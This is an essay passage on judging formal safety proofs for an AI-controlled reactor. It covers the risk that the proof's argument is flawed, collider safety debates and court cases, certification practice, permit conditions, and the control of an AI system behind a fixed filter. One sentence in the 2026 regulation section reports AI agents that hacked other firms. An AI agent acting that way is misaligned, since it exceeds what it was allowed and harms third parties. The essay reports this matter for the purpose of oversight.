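The pressure in the last row is higher than the 104 bar you would get by adding the effects of the two faults, because the pressure rises faster for longer. She could not have learned this from the list of assumptions alone. She could also have worked out, without seeing the supplier's abandoned drafts, that a five-second valve was dangerous.

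The explanation can also expose a mistake in the statement or the model. The engineer said that the pressure falls once the valve is open. A chemist who heard this might ask whether the mixture foams, since foam can fill the outlet with liquid and let the gas out much more slowly. The formal proof must contain some equation for the flow through the valve, but a chemist would be unlikely to come across it among several hundred thousand lines.

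Software can supply part of this without anyone understanding the proof. The supplier can prove a more general theorem that leaves *T* as a symbol, so the official can put in whatever opening time she measures. Lean can warn about an assumption that a proof never uses. But these methods only deal with assumptions that someone has already written down, and no one had written down an assumption about foam.

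An explanation needs testing too, particularly if an AI system wrote it, because it may sound right and have little to do with the proof. The official can ask for a prediction, such as the formula's maximum of 92 bar when the valve takes four seconds. Engineers can then run the plant's simulator with that delay under the worst conditions the model allows. If the pressure goes above 92 bar, the explanation is wrong. If it never goes above 75, the explanation has probably left out something important.

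### When nobody understands it

Nobody has to understand every line. The 40 million boxes are routine calculation, and reading them all would teach a person nothing beyond what the kernel had already established. The official also doesn't need an explanation when other people fixed the statement in advance, when the assumptions are few and easy to test, and when a failure would be harmless or quickly noticed. A compression program is a reasonable example. Even for the reactor, she might accept an unexplained proof if a separate mechanical vent protected the town.

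However, if the proof is the town's main protection and the supplier wrote the statement it proves, a missing explanation is a good reason to withhold the permit, because an explanation is one of the few ways people can notice a wrong definition or a missing assumption. The explanation matters even more if the company expects to change the feed or enlarge the vessel, because without it nobody can tell which changes are safe, and each one needs a new proof.

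Some controllers may be so complicated that no short explanation exists. The company could then put a simple filter between the AI system and the valves, with a rule like the one in the formula. The plant might run a little less efficiently, but people could understand why it was safe.

The official does not have to be the person who understands the proof. DeMillo and Lipton suggest that an AI company with an important theorem should send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it and answer questions. A public hearing on the permit could work the same way, with an engineer from the supplier taking questions from the plant's operators and the council's consultant. One of the operators is likely to ask what to do if the valve has not opened after two seconds. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes the valve opens within two seconds, and the official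 should not sign until somebody can answer.

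## Putting a number on the remaining doubt

Suppose the supplier has now answered the operator's question about a slow valve, and the application puts the chance that the vessel bursts at one in a million per year. The theorem rules out a burst while its assumptions hold, so this figure is the supplier's estimate of how often the equipment will break badly enough to burst the vessel. The official has seen statements, models and proof checkers go wrong, and the figure doesn't include the chance of such errors.

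### The chance that the argument is flawed

An expert who gives the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability on the condition that the expert's own argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

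The expert supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*). The formula's last term, which can be called the argument-failure term, is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is.

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then a catastrophe would have a chance of only one in a thousand. The total is

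$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6},$$

a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the argument-failure term. If the report had put the chance at 10 per cent, the same doubts would hardly have changed it.

A flaw could also mean that the expert has overestimated the danger. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, so almost any correction to such a tiny figure is upward. The formula also covers arguments that a disaster is impossible, where *P*(*X* | *A*) is zero and the argument-failure term is the whole risk.

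Ord and colleagues assume the one in a thousand chance of a flaw for illustration, and they think it rather optimistic. They cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. They add that the true rate of serious flaws could be higher, because journals may not retract a badly flawed paper. Lamport's count of errors in algebra papers would support a much higher figure.

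They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail. A calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and got an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Or the underlying theory can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from inside. A proof assistant would not have caught either of the last two errors.

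### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists answered that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group calculated that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below one in 50 million.

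Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ by the world's population of six billion, which gives 120 expected deaths. He thought that nobody would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that by the usual principles of risk analysis this small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. He stressed that the figure was an upper limit and that the true risk might well be zero. He complained that the physicists had presented the limit as reassuring by itself. The other group had even written that limits as weak as about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew the remark after Kent objected, and relied on theoretical arguments instead.

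Kent's paper had a mistake too. In 2015 he corrected a limit that he had accidentally doubled when copying it from the second group's work. His argument still held, but the error had been in print for more than a decade.

The calculation behind the 2 × 10⁻⁸ limit has about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the limit. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for the collider's safety. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They repaired the argument and got a limit below 10⁻¹² per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years.

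The Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva, raised a similar fear about microscopic black holes. CERN's management asked five physicists, four of them from its own theory division, to review the danger. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once. They added that cosmic rays had already produced collisions on Earth equivalent to about a hundred thousand of the collider's experimental programmes, without destroying the planet.

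The reviewers acknowledged a weakness in the comparison with cosmic rays. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might stay. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers, had therefore studied stars dense enough to stop such a black hole with Steven Giddings. They identified eight white dwarfs that should no longer exist if dangerous black holes were possible.

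Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case in three layers, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. First, black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would have stopped the ones produced by cosmic rays long ago. If they neither evaporate nor stay charged, the dense stars show that black holes grow too slowly to matter.

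CERN's Scientific Policy Committee reviewed and approved the work. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, shows that the conclusion was stated more strongly at each stage of review, although nobody had added any evidence. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The five reviewers wrote of "no conceivable danger". The committee called their work a "proof" and said that it excluded "any possibility" of danger. Mangano also mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small is no use to a decision-maker, because nobody can be anywhere near that sure that an argument is correct.

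Ord and colleagues then asked how good the argument would have to be. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster, *P*(*X*), must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume a chance that low without a substantial argument, and wanted more work done before the collider started.

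They were right that someone should have made the argument, but it does not look hard to make. Even if the white dwarf calculation were wrong, a disaster would require extra dimensions of space that let the collider make black holes, and those black holes would have to lose their charge and grow quickly without evaporating. It seems reasonable to put the chance of that combination well below 0.15 per cent.

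### What the courts did

Several people sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, and most of the courts rejected their cases without ruling on whether it was safe. A Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty gives CERN immunity. Johnson reports that the European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request in a short email that gave no reasons.

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the American government in Hawaii over the collider, to which it had contributed $531 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), this was less than 10 per cent of the construction cost, and the United States had no vote at CERN. The judge found that she had no jurisdiction, though she remarked that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists". In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy,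 et al* (2010), three judges held that Wagner's "speculative fear of future harm" did not entitle him to sue, and that a ruling against the American government would not stop CERN.

Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), came closer to addressing the substance. It held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that science must be able to rule out an apocalyptic outcome for practical purposes. But it also held that everyone has to bear the uncertainty beyond the limits of present knowledge. The woman who brought the case had to explain how the disaster could happen, and could not just demand that the government disprove it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, anyone could block any research project by inventing a suitable warning. It rejected her complaint because she could not "give a coherent account of how her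 fears would come about", in the translation quoted by *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, a German court later went further, concluding from CERN's own safety reports of 2003 and 2008 that a hazard was impossible. The court treated *P*(*X* | *A*) as if it were *P*(*X*).

The reactor official should not expect so much deference from a court. How a pressure vessel bursts is well known, so the town council could easily explain its fears coherently. Johnson describes a 1946 American case in which a railway wanted to stop a coal company from mining under a mountainside. A landslide onto a passing train was unlikely, and the trial judge refused to stop the mining. The appeal court reversed the decision, saying it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

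### The reactor calculation

To apply the formula, the official needs five numbers. Those below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly risk of a burst if the argument is sound (the supplier's claim) | 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance that the formal statement is wrong | 0.5% |
| Chance that the model of the plant is wrong | 1% |
| Chance that the proof contains an invalid inference | 1% |
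| Yearly risk of a burst if any of these is wrong | 10⁻³ |

The 1 per cent for an invalid inference is for a proof that people have read but no program has checked. If the three kinds of mistake are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.995 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 2.5\%.$$

The yearly risk is then

$$0.975 \times 10^{-6} + 0.025 \times 10^{-3} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-5},$$

or about one in 39,000, which is 26 times the supplier's claim.

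Now suppose that two proof checkers accept the proof. If they had the shared weakness worked out earlier, both would pass a false proof about 0.1 per cent of the time, so the chance that the proof is invalid and both miss it is about 1% × 0.1%, or 10⁻⁵. The chance of at least one mistake falls to 1.5 per cent, and the yearly risk to

$$0.985 \times 10^{-6} + 0.015 \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-5}.$$

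Machine checking has made an invalid inference a thousand times less likely, but it has cut the total risk by only about two-fifths. The total is still sixteen times the claimed risk, because the kernel cannot check whether the statement and the model are correct.

The yearly risk of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ is an average over two possibilities. Most probably the argument is sound and the plant is as safe as the supplier claims, but there is a 1.5 per cent chance that it is a thousand times more dangerous. A few years without an accident would do little to show which is true. If a hundred plants used the same controller and proof, they would all share any flaw, and if there were one, a plant would burst about every ten years.

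### Comparing the result with official limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has published figures for how much risk it will tolerate. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards, describes three regions of risk. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and risk below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. Risk between the two limits is tolerable only if the company has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every further precaution unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

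HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives the limits. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For workers, the upper limit is one in 1,000. Separately, the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should not exceed one in 5,000.

The risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies use these limits widely and often badly. One easy mistake would be to compare the chance that the vessel bursts with a limit on the chance that a particular person dies. The two chances are equal only if a burst would certainly kill that person. To be cautious, the official can assume this of the nearest neighbour, but she should also remember that the neighbour may face other dangers from the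 same site, which the proof does not cover.

The supplier's figure puts the neighbour's risk at one in a million, at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, so the company could argue that it need do no more. The corrected figure, 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, is in the middle region, where the official can still grant the permit, but only after the company shows that it has taken every reasonable precaution. The risk of a burst that killed 50 people would also be well below the limit for large accidents, 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

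### If a million people could die

Suppose instead that the plant stored enough poison to kill a million people in a nearby city. The argument is as good as before, but a yearly risk of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ now means 16 expected deaths a year, and even the supplier's own figure means one.

HSE gives no limit for an accident of this size. If its limit for 50 deaths is tightened in proportion to the number killed, the result is

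$$2 \times 10^{-4} \times \frac{50}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-8} \text{ per year}.$$

Kent used the same kind of scaling for colliders. He started from a British rule for radioactive waste, which allowed about a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing roughly five people, and arrived at a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year on the chance of killing everyone. He thought a stricter limit was defensible, since people may reasonably dislike one huge disaster more than many small ones that kill the same number in total.

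The reactor's risk is 1,600 times the scaled limit, and more checking cannot bring it within that limit. Even if the supplier's claimed risk were zero, the chance of a flaw in the argument would have to be below 10⁻⁵ to meet the limit, because the yearly risk is 10⁻³ if the argument is flawed. Nobody can be 99.999 per cent sure that a model of a chemical plant has left nothing out. The official should refuse the permit unless the company makes such an accident physically impossible, for instance by keeping much less of the poison on the site.

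### Objections to the calculation

An engineer may object that the inputs are guesses, and invented numbers can do harm. Kent writes that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have halted the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. The scientists' written analysis contains no such figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested decades later that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large.

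But leaving out the argument-failure term amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is a worse guess than 1.5 per cent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and had to work from rough expert judgement, as people usually do when they can't avoid a decision.

The official can also protect herself by using ranges. If the chance of a flaw is between 0.5 and 5 per cent, and the yearly risk given a flaw is between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², the total could be between about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. The top of that range is above HSE's limit for the public. The range is too wide for her to estimate the risk even to within a factor of a hundred, but she can conclude that the supplier's figure is an underestimate and that she needs better evidence before she relies on being in the middle region.

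A more serious objection is that nobody can know the risk if the argument is flawed, since there are countless ways for an argument to be flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that for the collider "we really have very little idea" what this number is. The risk is easier to estimate for a reactor. If the proof is worthless, the reactor is still a chemical plant run by unproved software, and engineers have records of similar plants. Those records are an imperfect guide, because an AI controller may fail in new ways and the company may have cut its safety margins because it trusted the proof.

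When records are lacking, the official can work backwards. To keep the total below 10⁻⁵ with a 1.5 per cent chance of a flaw, the yearly risk given a flaw must be below about 6 × 10⁻⁴. She can then ask the plant's engineers what reason they have to think it is that low.

A final objection is that the method could block any action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so a large enough imagined disaster could outweigh any benefit. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel. Their reply resembles the German court's demand for a coherent account of the danger.

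For the reactor, a better reply is that refusing the permit also carries a risk. If similar plants with human operators burst once in 10,000 years, the AI system, at 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, is about six times safer, and the calculation favours granting the permit. The official should apply the same formula to the human operators, including the chance that the figure for them is wrong. If a million lives were at stake, neither option would be safe enough, and the official would have to ask whether the plant should exist.

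Ord and colleagues concede that their own argument could also be flawed. In their example, a reader who gives their argument only a 10 per cent chance of being right should still raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Which check to buy next

The official can use the same numbers to see where money would do the most good. Each row of the table starts from the machine-checked proof and changes one thing. The size of each improvement is again illustrative.

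| Measure | What it changes | Yearly risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| More proof checkers | Invalid inference: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Outside experts restate and test the formal statement | Wrong statement: 0.5% to 0.1% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Plant tests and an independent review of the model | Wrong model: 1% to 0.2% | 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A separate mechanical vent that works nine times in ten | Risk of a burst, whether or not the argument is sound: a tenth of before | 0.16 × 10⁻⁵ |

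More proof checkers would lower the total by less than a thousandth, so the official should stop buying them. The best check on the argument is the one on the model. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a companion paper from 2000, Kent suggested using two teams for it. One makes the case for safety, and the other looks for flaws in that case and for things that could go wrong. For the reactor, the second team should include a chemist and someone who has operated such a plant, and its fee should not depend on what it finds.

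The yearly risk if the argument is flawed matters most, because the total is almost proportional to it. The vent reduces this risk even if no one finds the flaw. With the vent and the checks on the statement and the model, the total would be about 4 × 10⁻⁷, below the supplier's original claim.

The vent belongs in the table only if it works when the controller's model is wrong. If the mixture foams, as the chemist feared, the foam could clog both the vent and the relief valve. A laboratory can test for foaming in an afternoon, so the official should order that test before the company orders the vent.

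## What regulators and other institutions can require

Suppose the laboratory finds that the mixture does not foam, the company fits the vent, and the official is ready to grant the permit. She still has to decide which conditions to attach. She can borrow some from the people who approve aircraft, railways and secure computers. They have worked with proofs for decades, and they all ask for other evidence as well.

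### Aircraft

Companies usually get airborne software approved by showing that it complies with DO-178C, which sets objectives for every stage of the work, from the requirements to the finished program. RTCA, an American standards body, wrote DO-178C with its European counterpart. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, explains how these objectives change when a company uses proofs.

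*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) describes a draft of the supplement. Under the draft, a company has to show that its method of proof is sound and justify every assumption. Someone also has to check that the formal statement is a "conservative representation" of the requirement in words, so that anything that satisfies the formal version also satisfies the requirement. The reactor supplier's original theorem would have failed this check, because the sensor can read 80 bar when the true pressure is higher.

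The draft lets proofs replace tests for some properties, such as the longest time a program can take to respond. But Brown and colleagues write that for the program that runs on the aircraft, "testing will always remain mandatory". Proofs are usually about the source code, while the aircraft runs a compiler's translation of it. A company that relies on such a proof must show that the proven property still holds after translation. Tests on the real computer are valuable because they exercise the compiler, the processor and the program together.

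The draft also deals with missing requirements. Testers normally record which parts of the code their tests have run. If no test has run some part, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program does not need that part. A proof covers every possible input, so this record is no use for judging it, and a missing requirement could go unnoticed. The company therefore has to show that its requirements specify an output for every input condition. The reactor official could ask for the same thing, including what the controller must do when no reading arrives.

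If a company skips a check because a tool does the work, it may also have to qualify the tool, which means collecting evidence that the tool is reliable. Another RTCA document, DO-330, explains how. The rules are strictest for tools that could put an error into the software, and milder for tools that could only fail to detect one, such as proof checkers. The programs that search for a proof need no qualification if a qualified checker checks the proofs they produce.

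According to NASA Langley's *DO 330 case studies KT*, few companies had tried this, so NASA paid for simulated qualifications of several tools between 2014 and 2016. NASA Langley's *DO-333 Case Studies* reports that the DO-333 supplement greatly improved the prospects for using proofs as evidence, but that companies and regulators will need further guidance. A reactor regulator who insisted on a qualified proof checker might wait years for one. Several unrelated checkers would be a reasonable substitute.

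### Secure computers and a driverless metro

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. They have seven levels, and only the highest, EAL7, requires the developer to formally describe both the product's behaviour and its design and prove that the two agree. Few products reach it, and most of those are simple, such as data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction.

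For EAL7, the evaluators also repeat all of the developer's tests, whereas at the level below they repeat only a sample. They then try to break in, using the skill and equipment of a very capable attacker, because real attackers look for whatever the formal description left out, as they did with Wi-Fi. The developer usually chooses and pays the laboratory, but a national authority licenses the laboratory and issues the certificate. The certificate covers only one version of the product and the security claims the developer listed, so a buyer has to read the list.

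Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since it opened in October 1998. Its engineers wrote the safety-critical software with the B method. This method starts from a formal specification and turns it into a program in small steps, with a proof that each step preserves the specification. The resulting 86,000 lines of code required about 27,800 proofs, and people had to help the computer with about 8 per cent of them.

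The engineers did no unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, because the proofs already covered those pieces. They still tested the whole system, since people had written the specification and no proof covered the brakes, the doors or the track. The trains' computers also attached a check code to the values they worked with, to detect hardware faults while a train was running. The engineers reported no faults in the proved software during these tests or the line's first years of service. The reactor company could likewise skip unit tests of the controller, but it should still test the whole plant.

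### AI rules in December 2026

The newest rules for AI give proofs no such role. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

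Under the accord, the auditor has to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). An auditor could accept a proof as evidence of this, but none of the four layers calls for one.

On 3 December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

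The accord also does not specify who may act as an auditor, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly complains that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

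Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, a firm it pays to inspect its work, shows why an inspector's independence matters. Faculty belongs to Accenture, which buys Anthropic's services and runs a joint unit with it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Firma, która kontroluje Anthopic, jest od niego podwójnie zależna* (2026). Faculty may do an honest job, but a critical report could hurt both Faculty and its owner.

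The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to a model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

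The Commission may soon use these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month, after their AI agents hacked other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches. The power to evaluate models does not depend on whether the provider has a proof, and a proof does not entitle the provider to a lighter evaluation.

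Neither the accord nor this European power would apply to the reactor case, because the supplier's controller is not a frontier or general-purpose model. Ordinary engineering standards are more relevant. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends formal proof for the more demanding systems and advises against using AI to correct faults except in the least demanding ones. Both recommendations support putting a simple, proved filter between the AI system and the valves.

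### Conditions for the reactor

The official could attach eight conditions to the permit.

| Condition | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders review the formal statement before anyone checks the proof | No checker can notice a wrong definition | Several weeks of experts' time, and a new proof if the statement has to change |
| The supplier deposits the exported proof with the regulator | Someone can check it again after the next soundness bug | Secure storage, and a yearly re-check |
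| Several unrelated checkers accept the proof on the regulator's computers | A single checker may have a bug | A few days of computing |
| The regulator chooses the auditors, and a fund that all applicants pay into pays them | Auditors whom the applicant pays have a reason to be lenient, as in Gujarat | A fee for every applicant, and staff to run the fund |
| The supplier rewards anyone who finds a serious fault | The regulator cannot think of everyone worth hiring | The rewards, and time spent on mistaken reports |
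| The AI system takes over in stages | Faults can appear while there is still a wide safety margin | Months of lower output |
| The company monitors every assumption | The theorem protects the plant only while they all hold | Instruments, regular tests and false alarms |
| The permit lapses if an assumption fails or the system changes | The proof may no longer cover the plant | Lost production, and operators who stay in practice |

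Staged use could begin with the human operators running the plant while the AI system only recommends commands. Engineers would investigate any recommendation that surprised the operators. This stage is safe, but it does not show how the plant responds when the AI system is in control.

In the next stage, the AI system could run the plant with a lower threshold for opening the relief valve. By the engineer's formula, a threshold of 61 bar keeps the pressure at or below 80. If the threshold is 41 bar, the highest possible pressure is

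$$41 + 1 + 6\,(1 + 2) = 60 \text{ bar}.$$

Even if the valve took five seconds to open, the pressure would reach only 78 bar. The company could then raise the threshold a few bar at a time.

The official should treat staged use as a test of the assumptions, not as confirmation of the overall risk. If a valve opens slowly with probability *q* each time, independently of the other times, the chance of *n* prompt openings in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 prompt openings in a row is only 5 per cent, so seeing them is good evidence that slow openings are rarer than one in 1,000. To support the supplier's claim of one burst in a million years in the same way, a plant would have to run for three million years without a burst.

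The company also has to decide how often to test the relief valve. Suppose it seizes once in 50 years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. If the tests are *τ* years apart, a seized valve goes unnoticed for half that time on average, so the fraction of time that the plant has no working valve is about

$$\frac{\tau}{2 \times 50}.$$

This is 1 per cent with yearly tests and less than 0.1 per cent with monthly tests. The company will object that each test interrupts production, and the official can use the formula to decide how often testing is worth the interruption.

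A reward for finding a serious flaw in an argument has to be large enough to attract experts who could earn good money elsewhere. Suppose the argument has a 1.5 per cent chance of containing such a flaw, and an expert who searched for a week would find it two times in three. The expert then has a 1 per cent chance of earning the reward, so if a week of their time is worth $5,000, the reward must be at least $500,000. The supplier would pay an average of $5,000 for each week of searching, but a small supplier would need insurance against having to pay the full reward.

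Large rewards also attract mistaken claims, and AI tools make those easy to produce. Donald Knuth had to pause accepting error reports for his books even though his rewards are tiny. The supplier could pay only for a report that others can easily confirm, such as a simulated pressure record that satisfies every assumption and still goes above 80 bar, or a measurement showing that an assumption is false. The offer should cover documents and simulators, and forbid experiments on the running plant.

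The controller must not be switched off at once when the permit is withdrawn, because a sudden change can itself be dangerous. The permit should specify a safe response to each broken assumption, such as reducing the feed and handing control to the operators. The operators need regular practice at running the plant, or they will be poorly prepared to take over in an emergency.

The company may also be tempted to hide a broken assumption if reporting it stops production. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs. The regulator could treat the plant similarly, ordering a short pause after a prompt report and imposing a heavy fine if the company conceals a failure.

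### Objections to the conditions

The supplier may argue that delay will lead to deaths, and it could be right. In the earlier calculation, the yearly risk of a burst was 1 × 10⁻⁴ with human operators and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ with the AI system and its machine-checked proof, so three months of waiting adds about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ to the chance of a burst. Outside reviews of the statement and the model would reduce the AI system's yearly risk by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. A three-month review would therefore make up for the delay in less than two years of operation, but a three-year review would take 21 years to do so. The official should set deadlines for her own staff as well as for the supplier, and schedule the reviews, the computer checks and the valve tests to run at the same time.

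A long review may also be out of date by the time it ends. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. This is less of a problem if the permit depends on a filter that rarely changes.

Confidential inspection can protect most trade secrets, but it conflicts with the rewards for finding faults, because outsiders cannot check documents they have not seen. The supplier could publish the statement, the plant model and the filter for outsiders to criticise, and keep the AI system and the proof secret.

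A harder problem is that few people can review a formal statement about a reactor. The same handful might review every application, share the same blind spots, and hope to work for the suppliers later. Aviation has a similar problem. Two of the four people who described the draft supplement worked for companies that make aircraft or engine controls, and NASA had Boeing and Rockwell Collins write examples for applicants and regulators. There is no sign that this did harm, and these people probably knew the subject best. But the reactor regulator should rotate its reviewers, publish their reports, and always include a chemist and a plant operator who have no ties to the proof industry.

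The official should worry most that the proof could displace better evidence. A company that has spent millions on a proof may want to save money on valve tests, and a board that hears the word "proved" may stop asking questions. The official can require the company to name the theorem that makes a test unnecessary before dropping that test. The theorem might replace millions of simulated runs of the controller, but it cannot replace the test for foaming because it assumes how the mixture behaves.

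### When the company retrains the AI model

A year after the permit, the supplier may want to retrain the AI model on data from the plant. Retraining often changes millions of numbers inside the model and can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended. Whether the approval still holds depends on what the theorem is about.

If the theorem is about the AI system itself, the model's weights are part of the formal statement. A retrained model is a different controller, so the old theorem does not apply to it, and the permit should lapse until the supplier has a new proof. Some of the old proof may still be useful. Suppose it uses a certificate, a function *B* whose value is at most zero in every safe state. Two of the three conditions on *B* concern only the starting states and the dangerous ones, so retraining does not affect them. The supplier has to prove the third again, that the controller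 never leads the plant from a safe state to an unsafe one. If the old *B* fails this condition, the new model may still be safe, but the supplier will have to find another certificate to prove it.

If the theorem is about a filter, the permit can continue as long as the filter is unchanged and the model still cannot bypass it. But retraining can undermine an assumption. If the old model came close to the limit twice a week and the new one comes close 50 times a day, the relief valve will open far more often and may wear out. The company should report how often the filter intervenes, and return to the first stage of the trial for a few weeks after each retraining.

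Other regulators have had to decide which changes need a new approval. The Common Criteria authorities can extend a certificate to a new version after a minor change, but require another evaluation after a major one. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a "substantial modification". It exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use if the provider planned those changes and described them in the original assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI medical devices submit a plan that specifies future changes and how they will be tested. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

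The reactor permit could include such a plan. The supplier could retrain the model without a new application if the filter's fingerprint stays the same, the model passes the agreed tests, and the regulator gets a week's notice. Any change to the filter, the valve, the feed or the vessel would need a new review of the statement and the assumptions, and usually a new proof. Every time the plant's computer starts, it should compare the fingerprints of the filter and the model with the approved ones, and it should not hand over control if either is different. This would prevent the supplier from installing an update remotely without telling anyone.

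Some AI systems keep learning while they run, so they have no fixed version to approve. A proof about such a system's current parameters could be out of date within minutes. The official should allow this kind of system in the reactor only behind a filter that does not learn.
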